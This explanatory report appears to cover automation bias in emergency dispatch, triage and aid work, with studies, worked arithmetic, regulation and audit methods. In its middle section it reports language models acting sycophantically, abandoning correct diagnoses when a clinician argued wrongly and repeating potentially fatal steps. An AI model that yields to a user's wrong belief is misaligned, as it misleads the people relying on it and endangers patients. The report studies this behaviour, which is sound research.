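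The software could instead show the one fact that would most change the decision: "B's caller has not said whether she is confused." The dispatcher can check this in seconds, and doing so helps even if the software's ranking is wrong. No trial seems to have tested this format in dispatch, but two experiments support giving people information without a verdict. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people did better on uncertain claims when they saw the AI's evidence without its conclusion. The other experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their choices showed no bias without AI. When a biased model recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men,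 but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same kind of model only flagged a feature of the situation.

But a flag influences people less than a recommendation does, whether the model is right or wrong, so a service with a very accurate model would lose some of its benefit by showing only flags.

A third option is to argue for the opposite choice. Everett and colleagues' system did something similar by listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. When physicians revised their answers after seeing this, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Those figures reflect the AI's diagnoses as well as its arguments, so they don't show what the arguments contributed. A language model can also write a plausible case for either patient, so if it always argues against the dispatcher, the fact that it argues is no evidence that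 she is wrong. It should argue only when its own earlier ranking differs from hers, and the screen should show that the rankings differ.

The fourth option is a second human opinion. A colleague may notice something in a caller's voice that no record contains, but asking takes longer and occupies two people. It is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose the evidence gives B a 79% chance of being the more urgent, and a nurse is right in 65% of such close pairs. If the nurse independently favours A, B's chance falls to about 67%, and the ambulance should still go to B, so the dispatcher doesn't need to ask. If B's chance were 52% to begin with, the same opinion would mean the ambulance should go to A.

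The nurse should hear the facts before she hears anyone's choice. Otherwise she may anchor on it, as the AI did on the physicians' answers.

### Do explanations expose wrong advice?

Spitzer and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

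| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first answer) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed more of the correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning (91–94%) than with little or no explanation (81–90%), but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but these results suggest it may do so only in comparison with the list.

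Part of the gain also came from GPT-4 making fewer errors when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after a statistical adjustment for this. But when the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. The 30% figure is based on four wrong diagnoses shown to 23 radiologists.

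The result for the list is more striking, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop looking for other possibilities because five named options seem complete. The AI's advice was wrong on different cases in each format, which may explain some of the difference, since a radiologist can also reach the same wrong answer unaided. Still, a list that always has five entries is a poor way to prompt doubt. The prediction sets described earlier at least get shorter when the model's confidence is high.

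Leaving out part of the explanation may work better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, presumably because people had to work out the rest. But a dispatcher can't check a risk score the way anyone can check a path, by adding up its lengths, so an explanation is most useful to her when it names something she can ask the caller.

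### When a language model gives way to a user who is wrong

Unlike older decision software, a language model may change its answer to match what its user believes. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a simple way to measure it. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Errors that appear only the second time come from the added belief.

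*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult published cases. When the models saw a clinician's reasoning that missed the correct diagnosis, the share of their answers that included it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was significant for 14 of the 21 versions. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for the most resistant version, which was one of Gemini 3 Pro. Seeing an expert's reasoning raised the share by an average of 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the correct diagnosis from the expert's list.

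Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians rate how much harm each wrong next step could cause. On average, models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs.

A clinician then argued with the model. In some runs the model had picked a wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one. In others the model was right and the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

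| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 with little reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time a clinician disagreed, so its agreement was not useful evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with more reasoning changed its answer about four times as often when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong, so its rare concessions were useful evidence. But it also rejected nearly three out of four valid corrections. The best setting depends on whether the clinician or the model is more often right when they disagree, which a hospital has to measure. These models all have successors, which may behave differently.

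Models also responded differently to the way a clinician argued. GPT-5 with little reasoning abandoned a right answer more often when the clinician gave reasons (46%) than when the clinician merely asserted a diagnosis (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned it less often when given reasons (43%) than when given a mere assertion (74%). *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* found that, in 67 cases of brain aneurysm, three models differed in how they responded to descriptions of a patient's situation and feelings, and no framing consistently brought a model closer to the experts' decision. A rule for talking to one model may therefore fail with another.

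GPT-5's answers included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time when it worked alone, but only 65.1% when it was given a clinician's wrong reasoning. Lopez and colleagues tested one remedy, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. This closed the gap without reducing the benefit of good reasoning, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. A stronger safeguard is for clinicians to get the model's answer before entering their own, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily.

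A sensible rule for dispatch software might be to let a new fact, such as "She is drowsy", change the ranking, but not an opinion, such as "I still think it's A". The clinicians in Lopez and colleagues' study argued from facts that were already in the case, so the results support disregarding opinions better than they support acting on new facts.

### What agreement is worth

When two systems flag the same patient, their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 2% of callers are critical, and a system flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so the odds that any one caller is critical are 1 to 49. The system's flag multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.10, or 8, which raises the chance from 2% to 14%.

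If a second system is equally good and its errors are independent, two flags multiply the odds by 8 × 8, or 64. If it makes exactly the same errors, its flag adds nothing, and the odds still rise only eightfold. Most pairs of systems lie in between. Suppose that the second system simply repeats the first in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest:

| Share of cases in which the second repeats the first | Two flags multiply the odds by | Chance that the patient is critical |
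|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 57% |
| 10% | 35 | 41% |
| 50% | 13 | 21% |
| All | 8 | 14% |

Even a little copying removes much of the benefit. A service can detect copying by counting joint false alarms. Among 1,000 patients who were not critical, two independent systems would both raise a false alarm for about 10. If one system copied the other in half of the cases, both would raise a false alarm for about 55.

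If only one of the two systems raises a flag, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8, no matter how often the second system copies the first. A split result therefore changes a dispatcher's estimate only a little, so it is a good time to ask the caller another question.

Sources can make the same errors when they share training data, text or sensors, such as the overhead cameras behind the volunteer-checked damage map. Two language models that read the same call transcript will both miss a symptom that the speech recognition dropped. A person who has already seen the software's answer isn't an independent source either.

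Asking one model many times removes only its random errors. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps. But GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps, because it made those errors consistently. So a nurse should be less reassured by twenty matching answers from one model than by two from sources that fail for different reasons.

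### When to leave a case to a person

A system should give no advice and leave a case to the person when her expected loss on it, including the value of her time, is lower than the system's.

Let q be the chance that a patient is critical, and suppose, as before, that missing a critical patient is as bad as 20 needless responses. If the software's recommendation decided the case, the average loss would be 20q without an ambulance and 1 − q with one, so the software would recommend the option with the smaller loss. Now suppose that a dispatcher who questions the caller misses 10% of critical patients and sends an ambulance to 20% of the others. Her average loss is 0.1 × 20q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 1.8q.

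| Chance that the patient is critical | Loss if the software's advice decides | Loss if the dispatcher decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.21 | Recommend no ambulance |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.27 | Defer |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.56 | Defer |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.10 | Recommend an ambulance |

In this example, the dispatcher's attention is most useful when the chance that the patient is critical is between about 1% and 29%. Software that deferred whenever its estimate was near 50% would hand over the wrong cases, because at 50% the right action is obvious even though the software is very unsure whether the patient is critical.

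The dispatcher makes the decision whether or not an advisory system gives her a recommendation, so the practical choice is whether to show her one. The break-even formula from the section on measurement applies to each kind of case separately. In that section's example, the software should withhold its recommendation on any kind of call where it is right less than 73% of the time, if the dispatcher's other figures are the same for those calls.

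Both calculations require data that few services collect. Besides the software's confidence, the service must know how accurate people are on the same kind of case without advice. Estimating an accuracy of around 75% to within five points takes nearly 300 cases with known outcomes. A service that distinguishes 20 kinds of call would need almost 6,000, and more if it wanted separate figures for day and night. Once every dispatcher sees every recommendation, the service can no longer measure how well they do without it. Hiding the recommendation in a small random share of cases would keep the estimates current.

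The evidence for deferral is mostly indirect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team gave AI assistance to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than most of them, but on average its advice did not make them more accurate, because they gave it too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, getting AI advice only when they are unsure. The proposal fits the results, but the study did not test it. The Swedish dispatch trial did not test its blended decisions either, since they were calculated afterwards.

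Hospitals have more experience with dividing the reading of medical images between people and AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a system in which an AI and a person each read photographs of the retina and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This took much less human reading than using two human readers, and accuracy was comparable in some settings. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* describes a similar result in mammography, where one radiologist with AI matched the usual two. Unlike emergency calls, the images in both cases could wait for the next reader.

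Deferral can fail badly when the hard cases arrive together. Suppose a centre gets 60 calls an hour and the software defers on 20% of them, passing 12 calls to a senior dispatcher. At four minutes each, they take her 48 minutes. Then a chemical leak produces many calls unlike anything in the training data, and the share rises to 30%. She now gets 72 minutes of work every hour, so her queue grows by three calls an hour, and it would grow faster in a real disaster because the total number of calls would rise too.

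Her judgment also gets worse as she tires. If fatigue doubles the share of critical patients she misses, and the delay each deferred call causes to others does as much harm as 0.3 needless responses, the range in which deferring to her is worthwhile shrinks from 1–29% to about 3–10%. Software with fixed limits would keep passing her cases in which her decisions are now worse than its advice.

A centre could adjust the limits to the length of her queue, put the deferred calls where she can help most at the top, and decide in advance what happens to a call that nobody picks up within a minute. These measures don't fully solve the problem. In a chemical leak, the software's estimate of q may itself be wrong, so nobody can calculate which cases the software should keep, and the centre needs more people.

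### Two minutes, one ambulance

The dispatcher from the opening example has two minutes to choose between patients A and B. The probabilities are the invented ones from the previous section.

| Time | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | The software ranks the pair without receiving her choice. She reads both records and marks A | Partly tested: committing first was among the checks that reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, and Everett and colleagues found that an AI repeats answers it has received. Inference for emergency calls |
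| 0:20 | The software puts A ahead by only 52% to 48%, so it shows no ranking, just a question: is B drowsy or confused? | Inference: no trial has tested this form of deferral in dispatch |
| 0:20–0:50 | She asks B's husband, who says that B keeps closing her eyes | Inference, based on arithmetic |
| 0:50 | The screen reads "B was more urgent in 79 of 100 similar pairs. New fact: drowsy after a fall" | Partly tested: people can use evidence and flags well. Inference for adding the ranking |
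| 0:50–1:15 | She suspects that B is only tired after a night shift and types this in. The software has no data on night shifts and leaves the ranking as it is | Partly tested: Lopez and colleagues found that models that yield easily give up right answers. Inference for the rule that only facts with data behind them count |
| 1:15–1:30 | She doesn't call the nurse, whose opinion couldn't change the choice. She sends the ambulance to B and records why | Inference, based on arithmetic |

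She could still have chosen A at 1:30, and the software would have recorded her reason without asking again. If she had made no choice by 2:00, the ambulance would have gone to the patient she had most recently marked, so a disagreement with the software could never stop it from leaving. If the husband had said that B was alert, the chance that A was the more urgent patient would have risen to 62%, and the ambulance could have left for A at 0:50.

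## Responsibility, regulation and checks after deployment

If a dispatcher overrides the software's ranking and the patient it put first dies, anyone who reads the log can see that the software was right and she was wrong. If she follows the ranking and the other patient dies, she can say she did what the software recommended. One patient dies in either case, but if she expects more blame for overriding the software, she has a reason unrelated to the patients to follow it.

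Unequal blame can greatly affect whether a decision-maker overrides AI advice. If wrongly overriding the advice would bring her three times as much blame as wrongly accepting it, and she cared only about blame, she would override only when she was more than 75% sure the advice was wrong.

### How blame shapes reliance

Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a finding that AI had caught than for missing one that AI had also missed. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2 Minute Medicine, 2025) describes an experiment in which half of the participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, but 72.9% did so when the AI had found it. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were 65.2% and 78.7%. Participants had fewer details than real jurors would, so the gap in court may differ.

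Information about the AI's errors can reduce blame on the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but a third did when told how often the AI's negative results were wrong (Medicine@Brown, 2025). That information helps a radiologist who agreed with the AI. A radiologist who overrode a correct alert would benefit instead from jurors knowing how many of the AI's alerts are false.

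In a follow-up experiment, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors' views of liability depended on how the AI fitted into the radiologist's routine. A hospital may therefore reduce its staff's legal risk by changing the routine, whether or not the change makes patients safer.

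The experiments concern missed disease. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may only order another scan, and few patients would sue over that. In triage, this difference in legal risk probably makes nurses more willing to accept AI advice that a patient is "urgent" than advice that a patient is "not urgent". The resulting over-triage harms people further down the queue, who seldom learn why they waited.

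Blame also depends on what the AI recommends. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged physicians whose treatment had harmed a patient. Physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less liability than those who rejected it. But rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care did not protect physicians from liability.

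In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32.3%) reported concern about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

A hospital's own rules can matter more than the courts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it didn't account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, and she needed a physician's approval to override it, so the alert was closer to an order than to advice. Beebe also told Scientific American that alerts from a chest sensor the hospital introduced in 2023 were too vague to act on. It is also hard for a nurse to document why an alert is wrong when it comes without a reason.

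UMass Memorial Health took the opposite approach with KATE, its triage tool. Experienced nurses worried about the tool's errors and their own liability. According to TechTarget, managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local union's bargaining committee to assure nurses that they had the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. The health system says the accuracy of its triage levels rose from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, but it was running other improvement projects at the same time. Nobody seems to have measured whether the promise changed how often nurses overrode the tool.

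The promise also covers only discipline by the employer, so a patient could still sue. A nurse needs protection too when she reasonably follows advice that turns out to be wrong, or blame will push her towards overriding the AI. The fairest test in both cases is whether her decision made sense given what she knew at the time.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, not for triage.

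The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. They also object that the Act puts most of the responsibility on the developer, although automation bias is caused by both a system's design and the setting in which people use it. Developers can't control some parts of that setting, such as the length of a hospital's queue.

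The Act's list of high-risk uses, in a law of the European Union (2024), includes deciding who gets essential public benefits, classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatch and triaging emergency patients. Leaving the final decision to a person does not take a system off the list, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples from draft guidelines:

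| What the system does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends to an official whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Ranks applications for income support when resources are limited | High-risk |
| Listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition | High-risk |
| Ranks emergency-department patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis | High-risk |
| Recommends where to send crews to fight a wildfire | High-risk |
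| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | On the list, but exempt |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not on the list |

The Copenhagen alerts and the Swedish ranking of patients would both count as high-risk. Damage maps are harder to classify. A map that recommends where to send teams resembles the wildfire example, while one that only displays damage resembles the commander's screen. But a map can influence the decision without recommending anything. In Venezuela, the choice of what to colour could change which town seemed to need help first.

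The Commission published the non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

As of December 2026, the oversight rule does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

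| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, emergency calls and triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The National Law Review places medical devices in the second row, so triage software that also makes diagnoses may have the later date. Under the third row, a public ambulance service that installs dispatch software before December 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could use it until August 2030 without the oversight rule applying. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they must support that understanding.

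Lawmakers said the delay was partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Standards bodies can still improve the others. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could, for example, require developers to measure how often users catch the system's errors.

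### US guidance on clinical software

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (current version dated 29 January 2026), explains how the agency applies this condition.

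The FDA reasons that a professional who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the software's advice, and that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption from device regulation. Stroke and sepsis alerts count as devices, as does software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed a separate condition, but the agency still considers time pressure when deciding whether a professional can review the advice.

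The FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption have their software show which data are missing or unexpected. This would help a nurse decide what to ask next. But people may not review advice even when they can, as the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues showed. The FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases". A more convincing test would give professionals some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

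### The rule against surrendering discretion

An older rule in UK law also requires public officials who hold a discretionary power to use it themselves. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) explain in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials "fetter" their discretion if they follow a policy without considering the case in front of them. They delegate it improperly if they let an outsider, such as a software company, decide without legal permission. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules.

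Courts have rarely had to rule on automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues found that it had not become a major concern in disputes about fair procedure in any of the countries they examined. The clearest warning they cite is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. Courts found it illegal, and the government compensated many victims. But the calculation itself was unsound, so the case gives little guidance on how courts would treat an official who trusts a score that is usually right.

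The same guide recommends barring people from interfering when a system performs much better than they do. That could raise accuracy, but it conflicts with a legal duty to consider each case. Lawmakers could remove the conflict by writing the system's formula into law, so that officials had no discretion over individual cases. They would then need to provide another way to correct the formula's errors, such as appeals.

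### Humanitarian guidance in 2026

Two documents from 2026 offer non-binding advice for humanitarian work. One, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, reports that 75% of practitioners regularly use AI at work, but fewer than a quarter of organizations have a formal AI policy. It recommends naming a person accountable for each AI-informed decision, choosing reviewers with the right knowledge and authority, and making the AI's advice easy to override.

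It also recommends documenting every override. But if only overrides require a form, accepting the advice is quicker. People in the data-labelling experiment described earlier corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. An agency could avoid this by asking for an equally short record of both choices.

As the earlier triage example showed, checking minor cases can delay other patients enough to outweigh the benefit of the check. The guide therefore overstates the case for checking when it claims that a check always takes less time than would be lost by acting on a flawed finding.

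Lewis and Wiheba (2026) wrote *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* for governments. They start from the premise that the law of armed conflict gives duties to people, not machines. Officials must therefore understand the duty, judge the AI's output and take responsibility for the decision, which Lewis and Wiheba call exercising "cognitive agency".

One example is an officer who coordinates food deliveries with a model that forecasts hunger and suggests routes. The government should find out whether the officer would treat the forecast as background information, as a recommendation to follow unless there is a reason not to, or as decisive. The officer may not know, so comparing deliveries planned with and without the forecast would give a better answer than an interview.

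### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people are often unable to do the oversight that rules assign to them. In his view, the rules still treat their presence as a safeguard, which makes it easier for a government to justify a flawed tool because someone can supposedly correct it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's alternative, institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the public or its representatives would have to review and approve it.

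Much of the evidence supports Green. Skitka's students and the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were free to reject wrong advice but mostly failed to catch it. Giving such people the right to override advice doesn't help them recognize when it is wrong.

But people can oversee some systems well. Clinicians in the spinal X-ray study were usually right even when the AI was wrong, and when nurses who often agreed with TriageGO did override it, their changes did more good than harm. Zerilli and colleagues also cite simulated trials in which warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy may have counteracted some of their automation bias. So oversight has to be tested for each system, with the people who will use it and under their normal workload.

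Oversight also needs staff time. If a centre receives 1,200 calls a day and checking the advice takes one minute per call, the checks take 20 staff hours a day. A centre that buys the software without paying for those hours can't expect its dispatchers to do the checking.

Green's alternative can prevent an agency from buying a bad system, for example if a committee learns before the launch that a model is poor at assessing falls. But it can't replace a person who knows something about the case, such as someone who has heard a husband say that his wife is drowsy. An agency could use both safeguards by approving a system only after its own staff have shown in tests that they catch enough of the system's errors. If they don't, the agency should reject the system or show that it is safe enough without their review.

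### How to audit reliance

Staff, software and workload all change after approval, so the agency needs to keep testing. The most useful log records what the person chose before seeing the advice, at least for a random sample of cases. It also records the information available at the time, the advice exactly as it appeared on screen, the final choice and the reason for any change.

Reviewers should examine both overrides and a random sample of cases where staff accepted the AI's advice. If they review only overrides, staff will learn that they can avoid scrutiny by accepting the advice. Reviewers should judge each decision before learning whether it was an override or what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

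Reviewing cases after deployment still misses errors that neither staff nor reviewers notice. Asking staff how carefully they check the AI's advice won't find these errors either. In a survey of 65 radiologists, only four said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had called it negative, but the survey did not measure how thoroughly they read scans.

Trainers can test directly whether nurses notice wrong AI advice by inserting simulated patients for whom the advice is known to be wrong. A nurse who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81%, so the results are more useful for judging a department than one nurse. Planted errors should be rare, since frequent ones would make staff unusually suspicious. They must never affect a real patient's care, and a fake call should not occupy a dispatcher when real callers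 are waiting.

An auditor can also test whether people treat advice differently because it comes from AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms that another reader had already marked. They knew whether that reader was a person or an AI in only half of the cases. If they accept more of the AI's wrong marks when they know the source, knowing that the marks came from AI is causing over-reliance.

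A centre can measure what the advice contributes by withholding it at random, as in the Swedish trial. If it makes 40,000 suitable decisions a year and hides the advice in one of every 20, it would get 2,000 decisions made without advice. That is enough to estimate an accuracy of around 75% to within about two percentage points. Withholding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps and a short delay is unlikely to harm anyone. If good evidence shows that an alert saves lives, hiding it would be wrong. The centre could instead keep showing the alert and measure unaided skill with recordings of past calls.

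### When the audit sees only the people who got help

Even a carefully kept log can be misleading if the agency knows outcomes only for the people it served. Suppose an aid agency can help 100 of 1,000 households, and 150 are in severe need. The software picks 100, and staff replace 20 with households they know to be struggling. The agency later visits every household it helped.

| Group | Households | In severe need | Visited later? |
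|---|---|---|---|
| Software's picks that staff kept | 80 | 64 (80%) | Yes |
| Households that staff added | 20 | 12 (60%) | Yes |
| Software's picks that staff removed | 20 | 6 (30%) | No |
| Everyone else | 880 | 68 (8%) | No |

Staff replaced 20 of the 100 households the software picked. Of the households they removed, 30% were in severe need, compared with 60% of the replacements, so the overrides raised the number of households in severe need that got help from 70 to 76. An auditor may wrongly conclude that overriding did harm by comparing the replacements with the picks that staff kept, 80% of which were in severe need.

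The audit also makes the software look better than it is. Only 70 of its original 100 picks were in severe need, but staff removed many of the weaker ones before the audit. And the auditor doesn't see the 74 households in severe need that received nothing.

The agency can correct this by visiting the 20 removed households and a random 100 of the other 880. If eight of those 100 are in severe need, each represents 8.8 households, so the estimate for the 880 is about 70. The plausible range is roughly 30 to 130, but without the visits the agency would have no estimate at all. It should also keep some aid in reserve so that staff can help the families they find in severe need.

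Ambulance services have a different problem. Crews usually reach the second patient, but they measure her pulse and breathing later than if she had gone first. By then she may have got worse, so the measurements don't show how urgent her case was when the dispatcher chose.

### Losing skill, and what happens when the system fails

People who work with AI for years may become less able to work without it, as the colonoscopy study described earlier suggested. Zerilli and colleagues report that decades of research on automation have found a gradual loss of manual skills. The problem affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as automation improves. No comparable measurement appears to exist for dispatchers, triage nurses or aid workers.

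Loss of skill can also make the software look more useful. Suppose dispatchers were right 75% of the time before the software arrived and are right 84% of the time with it, a gain of nine points. If their unaided accuracy later falls to 68%, a new comparison will show a gain of 16 points, even though they are still right 84% of the time with the software. An auditor should therefore keep the original 75% as a second baseline.

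The lost skill matters most when the system fails. Disasters can cut connections just as the number of calls rises, as the earthquakes did in La Guaira. Suppose a centre makes 200 decisions a day, and the software prevents nine errors in every 100. Over 360 days, it prevents about 6,500 errors. On the other five days of the year, an earthquake disables the software and the centre has to make 1,000 decisions a day. If the dispatchers' accuracy without the software has fallen from 75% to 65% since the centre adopted it, they make 500 more errors over those five days than they would have before.

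On these figures, the centre should keep the software unless each error during the disaster does about 13 times as much harm as an ordinary one. It should also try to prevent the 500 errors, because they happen when no spare crew is available to correct them.

Regular practice without the software might help, but practising on real calls would lead to more errors, about 320 a year in this example if the advice were hidden in one of every 20 ordinary decisions. That could be more than the practice prevents, since a major earthquake won't happen every year. Once a centre knows that its software helps, simulated calls are a safer way to practise. The exercises should include a full outage, because dispatchers who lose the software may also lose the list of waiting patients.
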